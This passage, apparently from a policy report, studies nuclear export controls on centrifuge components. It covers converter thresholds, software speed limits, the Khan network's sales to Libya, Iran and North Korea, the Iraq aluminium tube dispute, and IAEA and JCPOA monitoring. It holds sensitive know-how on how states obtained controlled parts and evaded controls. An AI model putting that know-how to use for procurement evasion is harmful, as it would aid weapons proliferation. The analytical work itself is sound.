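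*Page 86 from FCO 372113* records the case for the ban, which was that Pakistan would take much longer to learn to make converters than to buy them ready-made. This is consistent with the doubts, because a country can have trained engineers and complete drawings and still need time to find parts, build a reliable unit and make enough of them. How much time depends on whether other suppliers also refuse, so the approach to other governments mattered a great deal. In December 1978 the CIA warned that the suppliers' best efforts had not been enough and that Pakistan might yet obtain the main components it was missing.

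Burdess had feared that a refusal would drive Pakistan's buyers underground, but in 1980 Emerson still reported another possible Pakistani order to the British government and reminded officials how much the company had lost on the Weargate contract, according to *Pages 8-9 from FCO 961107 Nuclear Power Matters in Pakistan 1980* (2023). The officials discussed amending the export order again, which suggests that the new units were outside the existing limits, but they doubted that this would work. A 1979 letter on grey areas, summarised in *Pages 5-6 from FCO 96991* (2023), had proposed keeping in touch with manufacturers and trade associations because nobody could list every essential item in advance. Emerson's two reports are good evidence for that approach, though Pakistan may also have used suppliers who reported nothing.

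### The present entry

Frequency converters are now on both of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's lists. A converter especially designed or prepared for gas centrifuges belongs on the trigger list. Any other converter comes under the dual-use list if it can drive a motor and meets three conditions. The Nuclear Suppliers Group sets these out in its 2023 text:

- It has a multiphase output of 40 volt-amperes (VA) or more.
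- It operates at 600 Hz or more.
- It controls frequency to better than 0.2 per cent.

Multiphase output consists of several alternating currents, each slightly out of step with the next, and most industrial motors run on it. A volt-ampere is roughly a watt for this purpose, so the 200 watts Habib allowed for each P-2 centrifuge is five times the 40 VA minimum. The power condition therefore excludes only tiny devices, and a converter big enough for a single centrifuge would still meet it.

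The frequency condition separates centrifuge power supplies from the great majority of industrial drives, which run pumps, fans and conveyors at much lower speeds. Unlike the British control of 1978, it has no upper limit. The last condition requires the frequency to be held to within 0.2 per cent, or 2 Hz at 1,000 Hz. For a rotor 100 mm across, that keeps the wall speed within about 0.6 metres per second of its intended value. The British control had no such condition, at least as ministers described it to Parliament, so it also covered less precise converters.

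Modern electronics have made the 0.2 per cent condition much less selective. The German manufacturer KEB tells its customers that all its converters meet the power and steadiness conditions, so whether a customer needs a licence depends only on the 600 Hz limit.

The entry covers both frequency converters and generators, whether their frequency is fixed or variable. According to a note, suitable equipment may be sold under names such as "variable speed drive", "AC power supply" or "electronic test equipment".

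### Machine tools and industrial drives

Many converters leave the country inside other products, such as a machine tool with a very fast spindle. Under the group's notes, a converter intended for particular machinery is controlled only if it would still meet all three conditions after removal. Officials must also judge whether it is the principal element of the product and whether someone could feasibly remove it for another use. They consider its quantity, its value and the know-how involved. One small drive in a large milling machine probably would not count as the principal element, but an expensive converter in a cheap machine might.

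This rule is sensible but hard for manufacturers to apply. The European Union amended its version of the entry in December 2014, and *EU targets high frequency drives* (Pye, 2015) reports that an apparently minor change of wording extended it to a much wider range of products. The industry disagreed about whether the rule covered only separate drives or also machines containing them. Firms that got it wrong risked heavy penalties, and some commentators mentioned prison, though Pye thought some of these readings overstated. Control Techniques, part of the Emerson group, whose Swindon firm had made the converters for Pakistan, took the cautious view that firms also needed licences to export such machines outside the EU.

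Drive makers responded by keeping most of their products below the limit. Control Techniques restricted most of its drives to 550 Hz, and Kollmorgen set a limit of 599 Hz on one mode of operation. Beckhoff's *Dual Use*, a notice for customers, also puts the limit between 599 and 600 Hz. These limits spare most buyers a licence application, but a customer who needs a faster motor has to order a different version and apply for a licence.

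### Software that releases performance

A drive with a limit of 599 Hz may contain the same electronics as a faster model, so its hardware may be capable of exceeding the limit on the label. Manufacturers save money by building one set of hardware and setting each version's speed limit in software.

Under a note to the converter entry in the group's rules, governments are to consider both hardware and software constraints when they decide whether a unit meets the three conditions. A drive whose software effectively keeps it below 600 Hz can therefore remain outside the entry. Conversely, KEB treats a drive as needing a licence if its software allows an operating frequency above 600 Hz.

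The list also controls software and encryption keys or codes specially designed to raise an uncontrolled converter's performance to the level in the entry. A separate item covers software that improves a converter already above the threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), the US Commerce Department's export control office, describes a matching American control on software for frequency changers. Without these rules, a company could legally export a drive restricted to lower speeds without a licence and later send the customer the means to run it at centrifuge speeds.

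A government's approval to export a listed item also covers the minimum software needed to install, run and repair it. The supplier may also send corrections for faults, as long as they do not otherwise improve the item's performance. An update that raises a converter's maximum frequency is therefore a new export, even though the customer already has the machine.

This control is harder to enforce than the 1978 one. Parkinson could tell Parliament that officials checked converter exports at the ports, but a code sent electronically does not pass through a port. Governments have to rely much more on manufacturers to know who has their drives, and to ask questions when a customer wants a higher limit.

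## How states obtained components despite the controls

Pakistan's first frequency converters left Britain legally because no export control list covered them. Later buyers got centrifuge parts in several other ways, and governments usually wrote a rule against each method only after someone had used it.

| Why the goods got through | Example | Rule written later |
|---|---|---|
| No list covered them yet | Pakistan's converters, Iraq's flow-forming machines | British order of 1978, centrifuge entries of 1984, dual-use list of 1992 |
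| The buyer ordered unlisted pieces of a listed item | Pieces for copied pressure gauges | Catch-all control of 2004 |
| A country with weak controls made or forwarded them | Malaysian parts for Libya, sent through Dubai | Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004 |
| The supplier's country was outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group | Pakistani centrifuges for Iran, Libya and North Korea | Resolution 1540 |
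| The buyer made them at home | Iran's rotors and bellows | None on the part itself, only on the tools and materials |

Pakistan gained most from buying early. In August 1975 S. A. Butt, a physicist at the Pakistani embassy in Belgium, approached a Dutch company about converters, according to Laufer's *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (2005). Four months later A. Q. Khan left the Netherlands with copied designs and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers. His plant at Kahuta enriched its first uranium on 4 April 1978, almost six years before the Zangger Committee listed centrifuge components in detail.

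Even a complete control list does little to stop a buyer who orders pieces of a controlled item. *Illicit Trade Networks* (Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, 2020) describes states that buy a foreign product to copy it, then import the less sensitive pieces they cannot make. One chapter covers copies of pressure transducers, the gauges operators use to monitor the gas in a cascade. The catch-all control can cover such pieces if someone suspects their purpose.

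The Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 within three months of Khan's televised confession in February 2004. It requires states to have export controls and to make private trafficking a crime. Many states have done little to comply. Albright and colleagues rated the export controls of 200 countries and territories in 2019 and 2020, and 150 of them earned less than half the available points. About 120 had no general export controls. In 2016 the Council adopted another resolution urging governments to do more about enforcement, finance and goods in transit.

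Pakistan was a harder case than a country with lax customs officers because the exporter was the state's own nuclear laboratory. Laufer notes that programmes under the defence ministry were exempt from normal export controls. In 1999 the government published an advertisement explaining how to export nuclear equipment, including gas centrifuges. Braun and Chyba (2004), in *Proliferation Rings*, feared that developing countries would increasingly trade such technology among themselves and make the established suppliers' controls irrelevant.

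### Khan becomes an exporter

Khan's laboratory replaced its first centrifuge, the P-1, with the P-2, which did about twice as much separative work. This left Khan with surplus P-1 parts. In the mid-1980s he also reportedly began ordering twice as many components as Pakistan needed, using the suppliers he already knew.

Western intelligence services apparently missed the change. American officials had twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest Khan so that they could keep watching him, but they assumed he was buying only for Pakistan. An order for more parts than Pakistan needed looked much like an order for a bigger plant, so tracking how much Khan bought could not show where the parts would end up.

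Khan offered his goods to several governments. An Iraqi memorandum that inspectors found in 1995 describes a 1990 offer of a bomb design and help with enrichment. Iraq suspected a trap and seems to have declined. Iran and Libya bought from him, and North Korea received centrifuges from Pakistan, although accounts differ on the dates and how much the Pakistani government knew.

### Libya's order for a complete plant

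Libya, the network's most ambitious customer, paid about $100 million. In 1997 it received 20 assembled P-1 centrifuges and components for 200 more. In September 2000 it received two P-2s as demonstration models and ordered components for 10,000. Habib's figure is 5 SWU a year for each P-2, so the full plant would have had a capacity of 50,000 SWU a year, enough for about ten bombs.

Laufer estimates that each P-2 has around 100 parts, so the order came to roughly a million, too many for a single workshop. In December 2001 Khan's associate Buhary Syed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman based in Dubai, signed a $13 million contract with Scomi Precision Engineering in Malaysia for 25,000 aluminium components. The company later said it had believed the components were for the oil and gas industry in Dubai, which is plausible for many of the stationary parts.

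Shipments from Malaysia began in December 2002, and four are thought to have reached Dubai before August 2003. In October 2003, the authorities stopped the German-owned ship BBC China on its way to Libya and removed centrifuge components from it at the Italian port of Taranto. Laufer says the components were enough for 1,000 machines, while Braun and Chyba say several thousand. Either amount was only part of Libya's order.

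The search also missed a container of centrifuge equipment, which was still aboard when the ship docked in Tripoli in March 2004. Braun and Chyba report that the equipment included motors and frequency converters bought through a Turkish electrical firm. By then Libya had renounced its nuclear weapons programme, and its leader, Muammar Qaddafi, reported the container to American intelligence and the IAEA. The Libyans warned that other orders might still arrive.

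The seizure helped persuade Qaddafi to give up the programme, but Braun and Chyba also point to years of negotiations over lifting sanctions and to Libya's approach to Britain in March 2003, seven months before the ship was stopped.

Libya was far from being able to build a bomb when it stopped its program. Even if all 220 of its P-1 centrifuges had worked, each producing 1 to 3 SWU a year, they would have taken between 8 and 23 years to produce the 5,000 SWU needed for one weapon. Libya also had too little uranium. In 2001 it obtained 1.87 tons of uranium hexafluoride, which contains about 1.3 tons of uranium. By Krass's figures, making 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium takes more than 4 tons of natural uranium.

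Libya's P-2 plant was much further from completion than the seized cargo might suggest. The Malaysian contract covered only 2.5 per cent of the million parts. It was for aluminium parts, but a P-2 rotor is made of maraging steel, so the Malaysian factory cannot have been supplying the rotor tubes. Libya needed another source for these, and a centrifuge cannot work without them. Khan's network was offering an almost complete plant, and Libya seems to have had little industry of its own to replace whatever failed to arrive. Iran and North Korea received far less finished equipment per machine they eventually built, but they learned to make the rest.

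Pakistan did little to deter anyone from copying Khan. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him in 2004. At a House Committee on International Relations hearing, *The A.Q. Khan Network* (2006), subcommittee chairman Edward Royce said that Pakistan had just released the last of about a dozen detainees and had prosecuted none of them. Foreign investigators could not question Khan in person. David Albright told the same hearing that the United States had not answered Swiss requests for help for over a year. The Swiss were pursuing three members of the Tinner family, engineers in the network who had also worked with the CIA.

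### Iran learns to make its own

Iran received its first centrifuge drawings and components in 1987. By 1995 Khan had reportedly shipped it more than 2,000 components and sub-assemblies, first for the P-1 and later for the P-2. Pakistan maintains that the transfers ended in 1991, but Tahir told the Malaysian police that he sold Iran two containers of used equipment in 1994 and 1995 for $3 million.

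By 1995, Iran could reportedly assemble 500 working P-1s from these parts, others bought abroad and some it made itself, but it was slow to turn them into a plant. It admitted only to small tests with uranium gas, in 1999 and 2002. According to Wood and colleagues, it started a cascade of ten machines in August 2003 and tested its first full cascade, of 164, in April 2006. Diplomacy accounts for part of the delay between the two cascades, because Iran suspended enrichment from November 2003 until January 2006.

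Contamination on imported parts also revealed their foreign origin. In 2003 IAEA inspectors found traces of highly enriched uranium at Natanz and at a workshop in Tehran. Iran said the centrifuge equipment had arrived contaminated, and so had to admit buying it from another country. Inspectors would not have found this evidence on a new rotor made in Iran.

In March 2004 Iran's military acknowledged having made P-1-type centrifuges at an air base near Tehran, and Iran resumed production that June after a pause. It later made large numbers of rotor tubes and bellows for the IR-1, its version of the P-1. Its production of both parts was significant enough that the 2015 nuclear agreement placed it under IAEA monitoring.

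Iran had therefore mastered rotors and bellows, the two parts that supplier governments most wanted to deny it, and export controls on the finished parts no longer had much effect. But it still sought foreign goods that it could not make well enough itself. Albright and colleagues examine its purchases of high-strength carbon fibre, which it uses in its more powerful centrifuges. In the early 2000s, Iranian representatives had also asked European middlemen about buying tens of thousands of magnets for P-2 centrifuges.

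The best-documented case concerns a network centred in China that supplied Iran's nuclear, missile and military programmes. One member, Cheng, pleaded guilty to six charges in an American court and received a nine-year sentence in 2016. Albright, who was an expert witness for the prosecution, and his colleagues used the emails and chat records from the case. The goods included pressure transducers from the American manufacturer MKS, and the case files also cover bellows for vacuum valves. These bellows are small parts of an ordinary industrial valve, not rotor bellows, which suggests how far down the supply chain some of Iran's foreign purchases had moved.

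Court records describe only the buyers who were caught, so they are better evidence of what Iran wanted from abroad than of what it could no longer get.

### North Korea's starter kit

North Korea reduced its reliance on imports the most. It began enrichment research in the late 1980s and bought vacuum equipment from European firms that also sold to Iran, Iraq, Libya and Pakistan, according to *North Korea's Long Path to Uranium Enrichment Capacity* (2020), a history by Heinonen, a former IAEA official. Like Iran and Libya, it ran into difficulties and turned to Pakistan, which sent it about two dozen P-1 and P-2 centrifuges. Musharraf confirmed the transfer in his memoirs. Heinonen calls the centrifuges a "starter kit" because North Korea still had to learn how to manufacture them and run them together.

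North Korea bought centrifuge materials in bulk. The purchases that Albright identified from 2002 and 2003 could have been enough for 8,000 to 12,000 P-2-type centrifuges, and further orders up to 2008 could have supplied several thousand more. At least one shipment failed to arrive, because in April 2003 the German authorities had a cargo of strong aluminium tubing stopped in Egypt. Braun and Chyba say the tubes were meant for about 4,000 rotors, but Laufer says their specifications matched the outer casings of P-2s. Casings are the more likely use because the P-2's rotor is made of steel.

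Purchases on this scale did not prove that a large plant existed. Albright (2007), in *North Korea's Alleged Large-Scale Enrichment Plant*, warned that officials were again reading too much into aluminium tubes. Three years later North Korea showed visitors an enrichment plant, which confirmed that it had at least one.

In November 2010 the American nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker saw about 2,000 centrifuges at Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear complex. His hosts said they had started building the plant in April 2009 and gave its capacity as 8,000 SWU a year, or 4 SWU per machine. Hecker (2011) recalled that they also claimed to have used only their own resources and talent. They had reason to boast, and if the claim covers materials, the imports of the previous decade contradict it. But it is hard to explain how North Korea built such a modern plant in 19 months unless it already had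 experience at another site.

### What the photographs of machine tools showed

Joshua Pollack, a proliferation analyst in Washington, and R. Scott Kemp of MIT suggested in September 2013 that North Korea had begun making the critical components itself. They searched North Korean journals, patents and research reports, which are hard to obtain and written in an unfamiliar form of Korean. Kemp told MIT News that they narrowed the search by looking at which factories the country's leaders visited and which workers won state honours.

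Researchers found signs that North Korea was learning, or had learned, to make uranium hexafluoride, vacuum pumps, frequency converters, magnetic top bearings and maraging steel. Pollack also noted that outsiders had observed large imports in the early 2000s but few afterwards. According to the Star-Advertiser's *U.S. experts*, he concluded that North Korea had the main know-how by 2009.

North Korean television and newspapers showed flow-forming machines, which can make P-2 rotors, in coverage of factory visits by the country's leaders. In *North Korean Flow-Forming Lathes*, Pollack compared the pictures and interpreted them as showing three generations of the technology. A machine at the Kusong Machine Tool Plant in 2006 had exposed cables and no computer control, and looked like a prototype. One at the Kanggye General Tractor Plant in 2009 had a computer control panel, and a more refined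 model appeared at Kanggye in June 2013.

Pollack acknowledged the main limit of this evidence, which is that he could not say whether any of the machines had made rotors. A metal cylinder standing on one of them might have been part of a weapon rather than a centrifuge. Kemp corrected one detail of his earlier post at Arms Control Wonk (2013), because a poster on a factory wall turned out to describe an ordinary press. He also told MIT News that the wider evidence showed a few activities on an industrial scale, but that others had perhaps got no further than research.

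Albright and Heinonen published a rebuttal the next month. The Diplomat's *Experts Disagree on Recent North Korean Nuke Advances* (2013) reports that they accepted the technical findings but rejected the pessimistic conclusion about policy. Pollack had said the strategy of export controls, sanctions and interdiction "has probably reached its limit of effectiveness". Albright and Heinonen replied that North Korea still depended on Chinese support, according to Space Daily's *US think tank disputes NKorea nuclear progress report* (2013). They agreed that the photographs showed flow-forming machines, but said nobody knew where all the machines had been built.

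Both sides could be right. If North Korea made its rotors on imported machines, it had avoided the controls on rotors but not those on machine tools. China could slow the programme considerably by enforcing its own rules, at least until the existing machines wore out or North Korea learned to build more. Pollack suspected that North Korea had already built the machine at Kusong. In a follow-up at Arms Control Wonk (2014), he treated a machine's origin as less important than its presence in the country, which is reasonable unless the machine needs foreign spare parts.

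The lack of observed imports is also ambiguous. In 2020, Heinonen knew of no evidence that North Korea had ever bought maraging steel, which its P-2-type rotors should need. North Korea might have made the steel, bought it without anyone noticing, or used a weaker material and accepted a lower output. Heinonen thought lower-quality materials were a real possibility. He also noted that North Korea had used carbon fibre in its recent missiles and could use it in centrifuges.

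The Security Council banned nuclear-related sales to North Korea in 2006. In 2009 it strengthened the ban and set up a panel of experts to monitor compliance. According to Heinonen, in its reports after 2013 the panel tracked known sites by satellite but gave no tangible information about what North Korea was acquiring.

### More plants by 2026

North Korea has since enlarged its enrichment programme several times over, despite the ban. The IAEA has had no inspectors there since 2009 and follows the work through satellite images and published material. In a report of 28 August 2026, it identified a second enrichment plant at Yongbyon by matching state media photographs of a visit by Kim Jong Un with satellite images taken during the building's construction. The two-storey building could hold up to 28 cascades, according to The Korea Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment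 facility, IAEA says* (2026).

The plant Hecker saw had six cascades. If the new cascades are the same size and their machines are no better, 28 cascades would contain about 9,300 centrifuges and produce about 37,000 SWU a year, enough for seven bombs. The cascades may well differ, and North Korean state media described the plant's technology as "more sophisticated". Davenport (2026) reports in *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility* that state media also quoted Kim as saying that capacity to produce weapon-grade material had more than doubled in five years.

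North Korea is also building another extension to the original Yongbyon plant. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, told the agency's board in November that builders began the work in mid-September 2026 and finished the exterior by late October. The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) lists Kangson and Kusong as two other places where North Korea is believed to enrich uranium.

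Kangson, near Pyongyang, shows how hard it can be to tell an enrichment plant from a factory for centrifuge parts. Reports of an enrichment plant there surfaced in 2018. 38 North's *New Evidence Suggests Kangson Is Not a Uranium Enrichment Plant* (2020) argued that the site lacked the usual supporting infrastructure and looked more like a parts factory. The IAEA now treats it as an enrichment site, based on more evidence, though still gathered from a distance. It saw signs that an annex built in 2024 began operating in January 2026. The disagreement matters for export controls because the two kinds of site can look alike from above, and neither needs a visible stream of imports.

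Even the number of North Korea's enrichment plants is uncertain. In 2025 South Korea's unification minister, Chung Dong-young, said that the North was running four plants every day, according to ABC News' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026). The four plants named in 2026 include the new one at Yongbyon, which North Korea didn't announce until June 2026. Either Chung counted that plant before it was commissioned or he meant a different one.

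North Korea has installed thousands of centrifuges since 2010, but outsiders have seen few of the imports that so many machines would once have required. That makes Pollack and Kemp's main finding, that North Korea could make centrifuge components itself, look much stronger than it did in 2013. The lack of visible imports does not show that North Korea makes everything, because a programme that buys only materials, spare parts and the occasional machine tool would also leave few traces.

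### From machines to materials and tools

These histories suggest that controls generally push a programme from buying centrifuges to buying parts, and then materials and tools, and that each step is harder for governments to police than the last.

North Korea fits the rule best, as it went from sample machines to bulk materials to its own factories. Iran went from importing parts to making its own rotors, and then sought gauges and fibre. But Pakistan was buying both parts and materials in the 1970s, when there were few controls to influence what it bought. Iraq went in the opposite direction, buying factory equipment and steel first and turning to finished rotors when its engineers could not make them. Libya bought finished goods throughout because Khan was willing to sell them.

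A state's purchases therefore depend on what it can make and who will sell to it, as well as on the rules. A state that wants thousands of centrifuges and a steady supply of replacements has good reason to build its own factory even if nobody restricts its imports. Heinonen's account of North Korea describes a normal industrial progression from single machines to small cascades to a demonstration plant, which experienced developers expect to take about five years. Controls may have hastened North Korea's move to domestic production, but the programme would probably have made that move anyway.

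The second half of the rule holds up better, with one large exception. An order for finished rotors has almost no innocent explanation, unlike an order for aluminium, which could have many. Machine tools are harder still to control, because a buyer needs only a few and they have become much more widely available. 38 North's *Happiness is a Warm CNC Machine Tool* (2013) calls the spread of computer-controlled tools the fundamental technological driver of Khan's centrifuge programme and those it supplied.

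The Khan network is the exception. It sold finished components for well over a decade before the seizure of the BBC China's cargo, even though these should have been the easiest goods to recognise. By contrast, governments tracked and stopped North Korea's aluminium tubing, although it was an ordinary material. Even if experts could easily recognise a component, that offers little protection when the seller's government will not act and no expert inspects the shipment.

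The later steps are harder to police, but they are also harder for the buyer, so they do not always defeat the controls. Learning to manufacture rotors may take a state years, and Iraq never learned to make them from steel. Once a state has the skills, though, foreign governments lose most of their chances to interrupt its programme, and Kemp warned that they also lose their best means of judging how fast it is growing.

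## Inferring hidden plants from component purchases and production

A suspicious order leads investigators to a hidden plant only if several people act on it. A supplier or licensing officer has to notice the order, recognise what it might be for and tell a government, which has to tell others. Analysts must then decide whether the orders they know about indicate a centrifuge programme, and somebody has to find the plant. Western governments completed all these steps with Pakistan in 1978 and 1979, although some were slow to believe the evidence.

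### From an order to an address

The British inferred a centrifuge plant from Pakistan's orders for frequency converters, which a supplier had reported in March 1978. The Americans took longer to be convinced. According to the Wilson Center's *U.S. and British Combined to Delay Pakistani Nuclear Weapons Program in 1978-1981*, the State Department planned in mid-September to tell Congress that Pakistan was "shopping around" for centrifuge technology but faced "enormous" problems in developing it. By the start of November, the department supported a much firmer British assessment that Pakistan's piecemeal purchases of converters "of certain specifications" were directly related to a centrifuge plant, which Pakistan was probably assembling in secret and outside safeguards.

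Within days the United States sent its own warning to 12 governments. It mentioned both the converters and "highly sensitive information" that Pakistan was designing a nuclear explosive. That information gave the recipients a reason to see the orders as military. Even so, officials in Canada and Japan were surprised, and a West German diplomat doubted that Pakistan had any such intention.

Secrecy made the evidence harder to share, even within Washington. American arms control officials let an Energy Department official read a cable about the British approach but not keep it, although that department ran the country's enrichment plants. The State Department also asked its mission in Vienna to alert the IAEA discreetly. A senior IAEA official replied that inspectors in Pakistan were already under instructions to be "particularly alert". But those inspectors visited only the reactors Pakistan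 had placed under safeguards, not the centrifuge plant.

The converter orders did not reveal the plant's location. Pakistan had named the Rawalpindi Ordnance Factory as the customer in its 1976 enquiry, but the plant was at Kahuta, about 30 km east of Rawalpindi. By April 1979 the United States was sure enough of the enrichment work to cut off most aid to Pakistan. That June, assailants beat the French ambassador when he drove to see Kahuta. The plant had first enriched uranium in April 1978, so the purchases exposed it only after it started operating, but well before it could have produced enough for a bomb.

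Over the next three years, American officials used further intelligence about purchases to issue some 300 demarches. Williamson describes almost unprecedented cooperation, with daily contact between the intelligence agencies and the officials who drafted the demarches. Pakistan responded by buying through cover organisations at home and in Europe, Canada and the Middle East.

### Combining weak clues

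Most buyers of dual-use goods are innocent, so one odd order seldom proves much. Suppose that one buyer in a thousand works for a secret centrifuge programme, and that such a buyer is 30 times as likely as an innocent one to order a particular item. An order for that item raises the probability that the buyer works for such a programme from 0.1 per cent to about 3 per cent. A second order from the same buyer, for another item with the same ratio, raises it to 47 per cent, and a third to 96 per cent. The figures are invented, but they show why licensing offices gain so much by sharing information about orders, since three governments that each know of only one order would all have good reason to dismiss it.

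The calculation assumes that an innocent buyer's orders are unrelated, which is often wrong. A rocket factory that needs strong aluminium tubes will probably want flow-forming and balancing machines too, so its second and third orders are much weaker evidence than the first. Analysts also have to know that the orders come from one customer, and a buyer can hide that by using several agents.

An item's specification can reveal more than its name. A buyer using a stolen design may have to ask for parts that match it, and someone who knows the original design can recognise them, as the British supplier did in 1978.

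### What the size of an order shows

Order sizes can also give a rough limit on the size of a plant. If a programme buys $Q$ parts of one kind and each centrifuge needs $k$ of them, it can build at most $Q/k$ machines from that order. The number it can keep running is smaller:

$$N = \frac{Q(1-r)}{k(1+fT)}$$

Here $r$ is the share of parts that prove unusable, $f$ is the fraction of machines that fail each year, and $T$ is the number of years of replacements the buyer wants to stockpile.

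Pakistan's order for about 6,500 rotors, part of which Switzerland seized in 1981, shows how uncertain the estimate is. With no rejects and no spares, the rotors would equip 6,500 centrifuges. If a tenth of the rotors were unusable, a tenth of the machines failed each year and Pakistan wanted five years of replacements, they would equip only 3,900. At 1 to 3 SWU a year for each machine, the plant's capacity could be between 3,900 and 19,500 SWU a year. At 5,000 SWU a bomb, the plant could enrich enough uranium for 0.8 to 3.9 bombs a year.

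A buyer may also order parts years before it has a plant to put them in, as Iraq did in the late 1980s. The formula gives only the maximum that one order can supply. To calculate a maximum for the whole programme, analysts must also know about every other order and anything the state makes for itself. A centrifuge cannot run with a part missing, so the scarcest part limits how many can run, but foreign governments rarely know which part that is. Analysts cannot calculate any limit from an unconfirmed enquiry, such as the one for 100,000 ring magnets that caused the dispute of 2013.

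### Iraq's aluminium tubes

The most damaging mistake about a purchase began early in 2001, when American intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 high-strength aluminium tubes through a supplier in Hong Kong. The tubes were 81 mm in diameter and 900 mm long, with walls 3.3 mm thick. United Nations restrictions barred Iraq from importing them for any purpose because their diameter exceeded the 75 mm limit. Jordan stopped a shipment that summer.

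The CIA believed the tubes Iraq was buying were for centrifuge rotors. Their alloy was strong enough, and their diameter was close to that of some early centrifuges. Iraq had asked for more precise dimensions than CIA analysts thought a rocket would need, and it was buying the tubes secretly and at a high price.

The Energy Department's centrifuge specialists disagreed. The tubes had the same dimensions as the body of an 81 mm rocket that Iraq had copied from an Italian model, and Iraq had used tubes of the same alloy for these rockets since the 1980s. The walls were about three times as thick as those of the early centrifuges to which the CIA compared them. Extra thickness does not change the speed at which a thin-walled tube fails, but it makes the rotor heavier, which increases the load on the motor and bearings without increasing output.

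If the tubes were for centrifuges, Iraq had also switched to a much less productive design than one it had already run. The CIA estimated in a white paper of October 2002 that a few tens of thousands of centrifuges with tubes of this size could enrich enough uranium for a couple of bombs a year. If that means 30,000 machines for two bombs, each would produce about a third of a SWU a year. A carbon fibre centrifuge that Iraq ran in 1990 produced 1.9 SWU a year. Iraq might have returned to aluminium because it could no longer get anything better, but these tubes were a strange choice even for an aluminium centrifuge.

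Most American intelligence agencies sided with the CIA in the national estimate that October. The Energy Department still thought the tubes were probably not for centrifuges, although it agreed on other grounds that Iraq was restarting its nuclear programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau rejected both claims.

IAEA inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and could check the rocket explanation in person. They found about 13,000 finished rockets, with bodies of the same alloy, at the factory that made them. Iraqi engineers said they wanted more tubes because their stock was running low. On 7 March 2003 the agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq intended the tubes for anything but rockets. The invasion began less than two weeks later, and the Iraq Survey Group eventually reached the same conclusion.

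Some of the CIA's evidence fitted rockets as well as centrifuges. Iraq would have bought the tubes secretly for either purpose, because importing them was illegal. Their precise dimensions seemed stronger evidence for centrifuges, and the American army's rocket specialists supported the CIA on this point, but a presidential commission criticised the specialists in 2005 for overlooking the materials used in comparable rockets. The national estimate also cited Iraq's attempts to buy magnets, balancing machines and machine tools. Iraq's missile and rocket factories had uses for such goods as well, so these purchases were much weaker evidence for the nuclear theory than their number suggested.

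### What suppliers report to the IAEA

Until 1991 the IAEA dealt mainly with nuclear material that states had declared, and it had little information about equipment. The Additional Protocol of 1997 requires states that accept it to report their exports of specified nuclear equipment, including centrifuge rotors, bellows and magnetic bearings. They must give the item, quantity, date and intended place of use. If the importing state also has a protocol in force, the IAEA can ask it to confirm the details. Inspectors can then investigate any delivery that one state reports and the other denies.

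The export reports have several weaknesses. Governments send them quarterly, up to 60 days after the quarter ends, so the IAEA may not learn about a 1 January shipment until the end of May. The protocol's equipment list follows the trigger list of the 1990s and leaves out dual-use goods, which make up much of what a secret programme buys. The reports also omit smuggled goods and cover only completed exports, so the IAEA learns about refusals only if a government chooses to disclose them.

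The IAEA set up a unit to analyse nuclear trade after A. Q. Khan's network came to light in 2004. Its staff study trade data and published sources, and some governments have arranged for companies to send the unit suspicious enquiries they have turned down. This information fills part of the gap left by the official reports, but cooperation is voluntary.

The protocol also requires a state to describe every domestic site where it makes rotor tubes or assembles centrifuges, and the scale of the work there. Once a country no longer needs to import these parts, such declarations are more useful than any export report, though they still depend largely on the state's honesty.

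### Counting Iran's rotors and bellows

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), went much further. It covered both Iran's imports of centrifuge parts and its own production of them.

The deal created a procurement channel for imports. A government that wanted to allow a sale submitted a proposal to the Security Council, according to *Information on the Procurement Channel* by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. The council passed the proposal to a Procurement Working Group made up of Iran, the six powers and the EU's foreign policy chief, which recommended a decision. The channel covered goods on both Nuclear Suppliers Group lists. Depending on the item, Iran had to let either the IAEA or the exporting government check where the goods ended up.

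The channel made suspicious purchases much easier to interpret. Before the deal, analysts who learned that Iran had bought a flow-forming machine had to work out what it was for. With the channel in place, a listed machine that arrived without approval was a breach, even if Iran used it to make gas cylinders.

Few suppliers used the channel. By mid-June 2017, almost a year and a half after the deal took effect, governments had submitted 16 proposals, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Status of the Iran Nuclear Deal's Procurement Channel*. Ten came in the first five months of 2017 and concerned dual-use goods, two of which were going to Iran only for an exhibition. The United States left the working group in May 2018, when President Trump withdrew from the deal (UN Security Council, 2018). The other members carried on, and the group had met 99 times in all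 by the time of a later report, but it had no proposals under review in the latest period (UN Security Council, 2025). The low numbers do not show that Iran had stopped buying, because sanctions had deterred many legitimate suppliers and illicit ones would not have applied.

Inspectors monitored production more strictly. Iran had to give the IAEA an inventory of all its rotor tubes and bellows, including those inside finished centrifuges, and report every change for 20 years. Inspectors could count and number the parts. Iran also had to declare the flow-forming and filament-winding machines it used to make the parts, and the IAEA monitored these machines continuously with cameras and seals. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the aim was to verify that Iran made these parts only for work the deal allowed.

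If inspectors know Iran's opening stock of centrifuge parts, they can add the parts it makes, subtract those that break and compare the result with what is in storage and in declared plants. A secret plant would need rotors, so Iran would have to take them from the counted stock, make them on undeclared machines or import them outside the procurement channel. Counting could reveal that rotors were missing from the stock. It could not rule out a hidden workshop, but Iran would then have to hide the workshop and its supplies as well as the plant.

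### How the count was lost

Iran began to abandon its commitments under the deal in May 2019, a year after the American withdrawal. On 23 February 2021 it stopped applying them altogether, along with the Additional Protocol. For a time it left some of the IAEA's cameras running but withheld the recordings. In June 2022 it had all the equipment installed for the deal removed.

Iran had also been moving its workshops. In June 2021 drones attacked a building near Karaj, west of Tehran, where Iran was believed to make bellows or rotor tubes. Early in 2022 the IAEA reported that Iran was moving centrifuge manufacturing to Isfahan, but outsiders could only guess which building it had chosen. The Institute for Science and International Security's *New Activity at the Esfahan Nuclear Site* (2026) compares one candidate with the Karaj building because each has a long annex along one side. The similarity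 is a reasonable lead, but many ordinary factories have annexes, and Iran built this one in late 2020, more than a year before the IAEA's notice.

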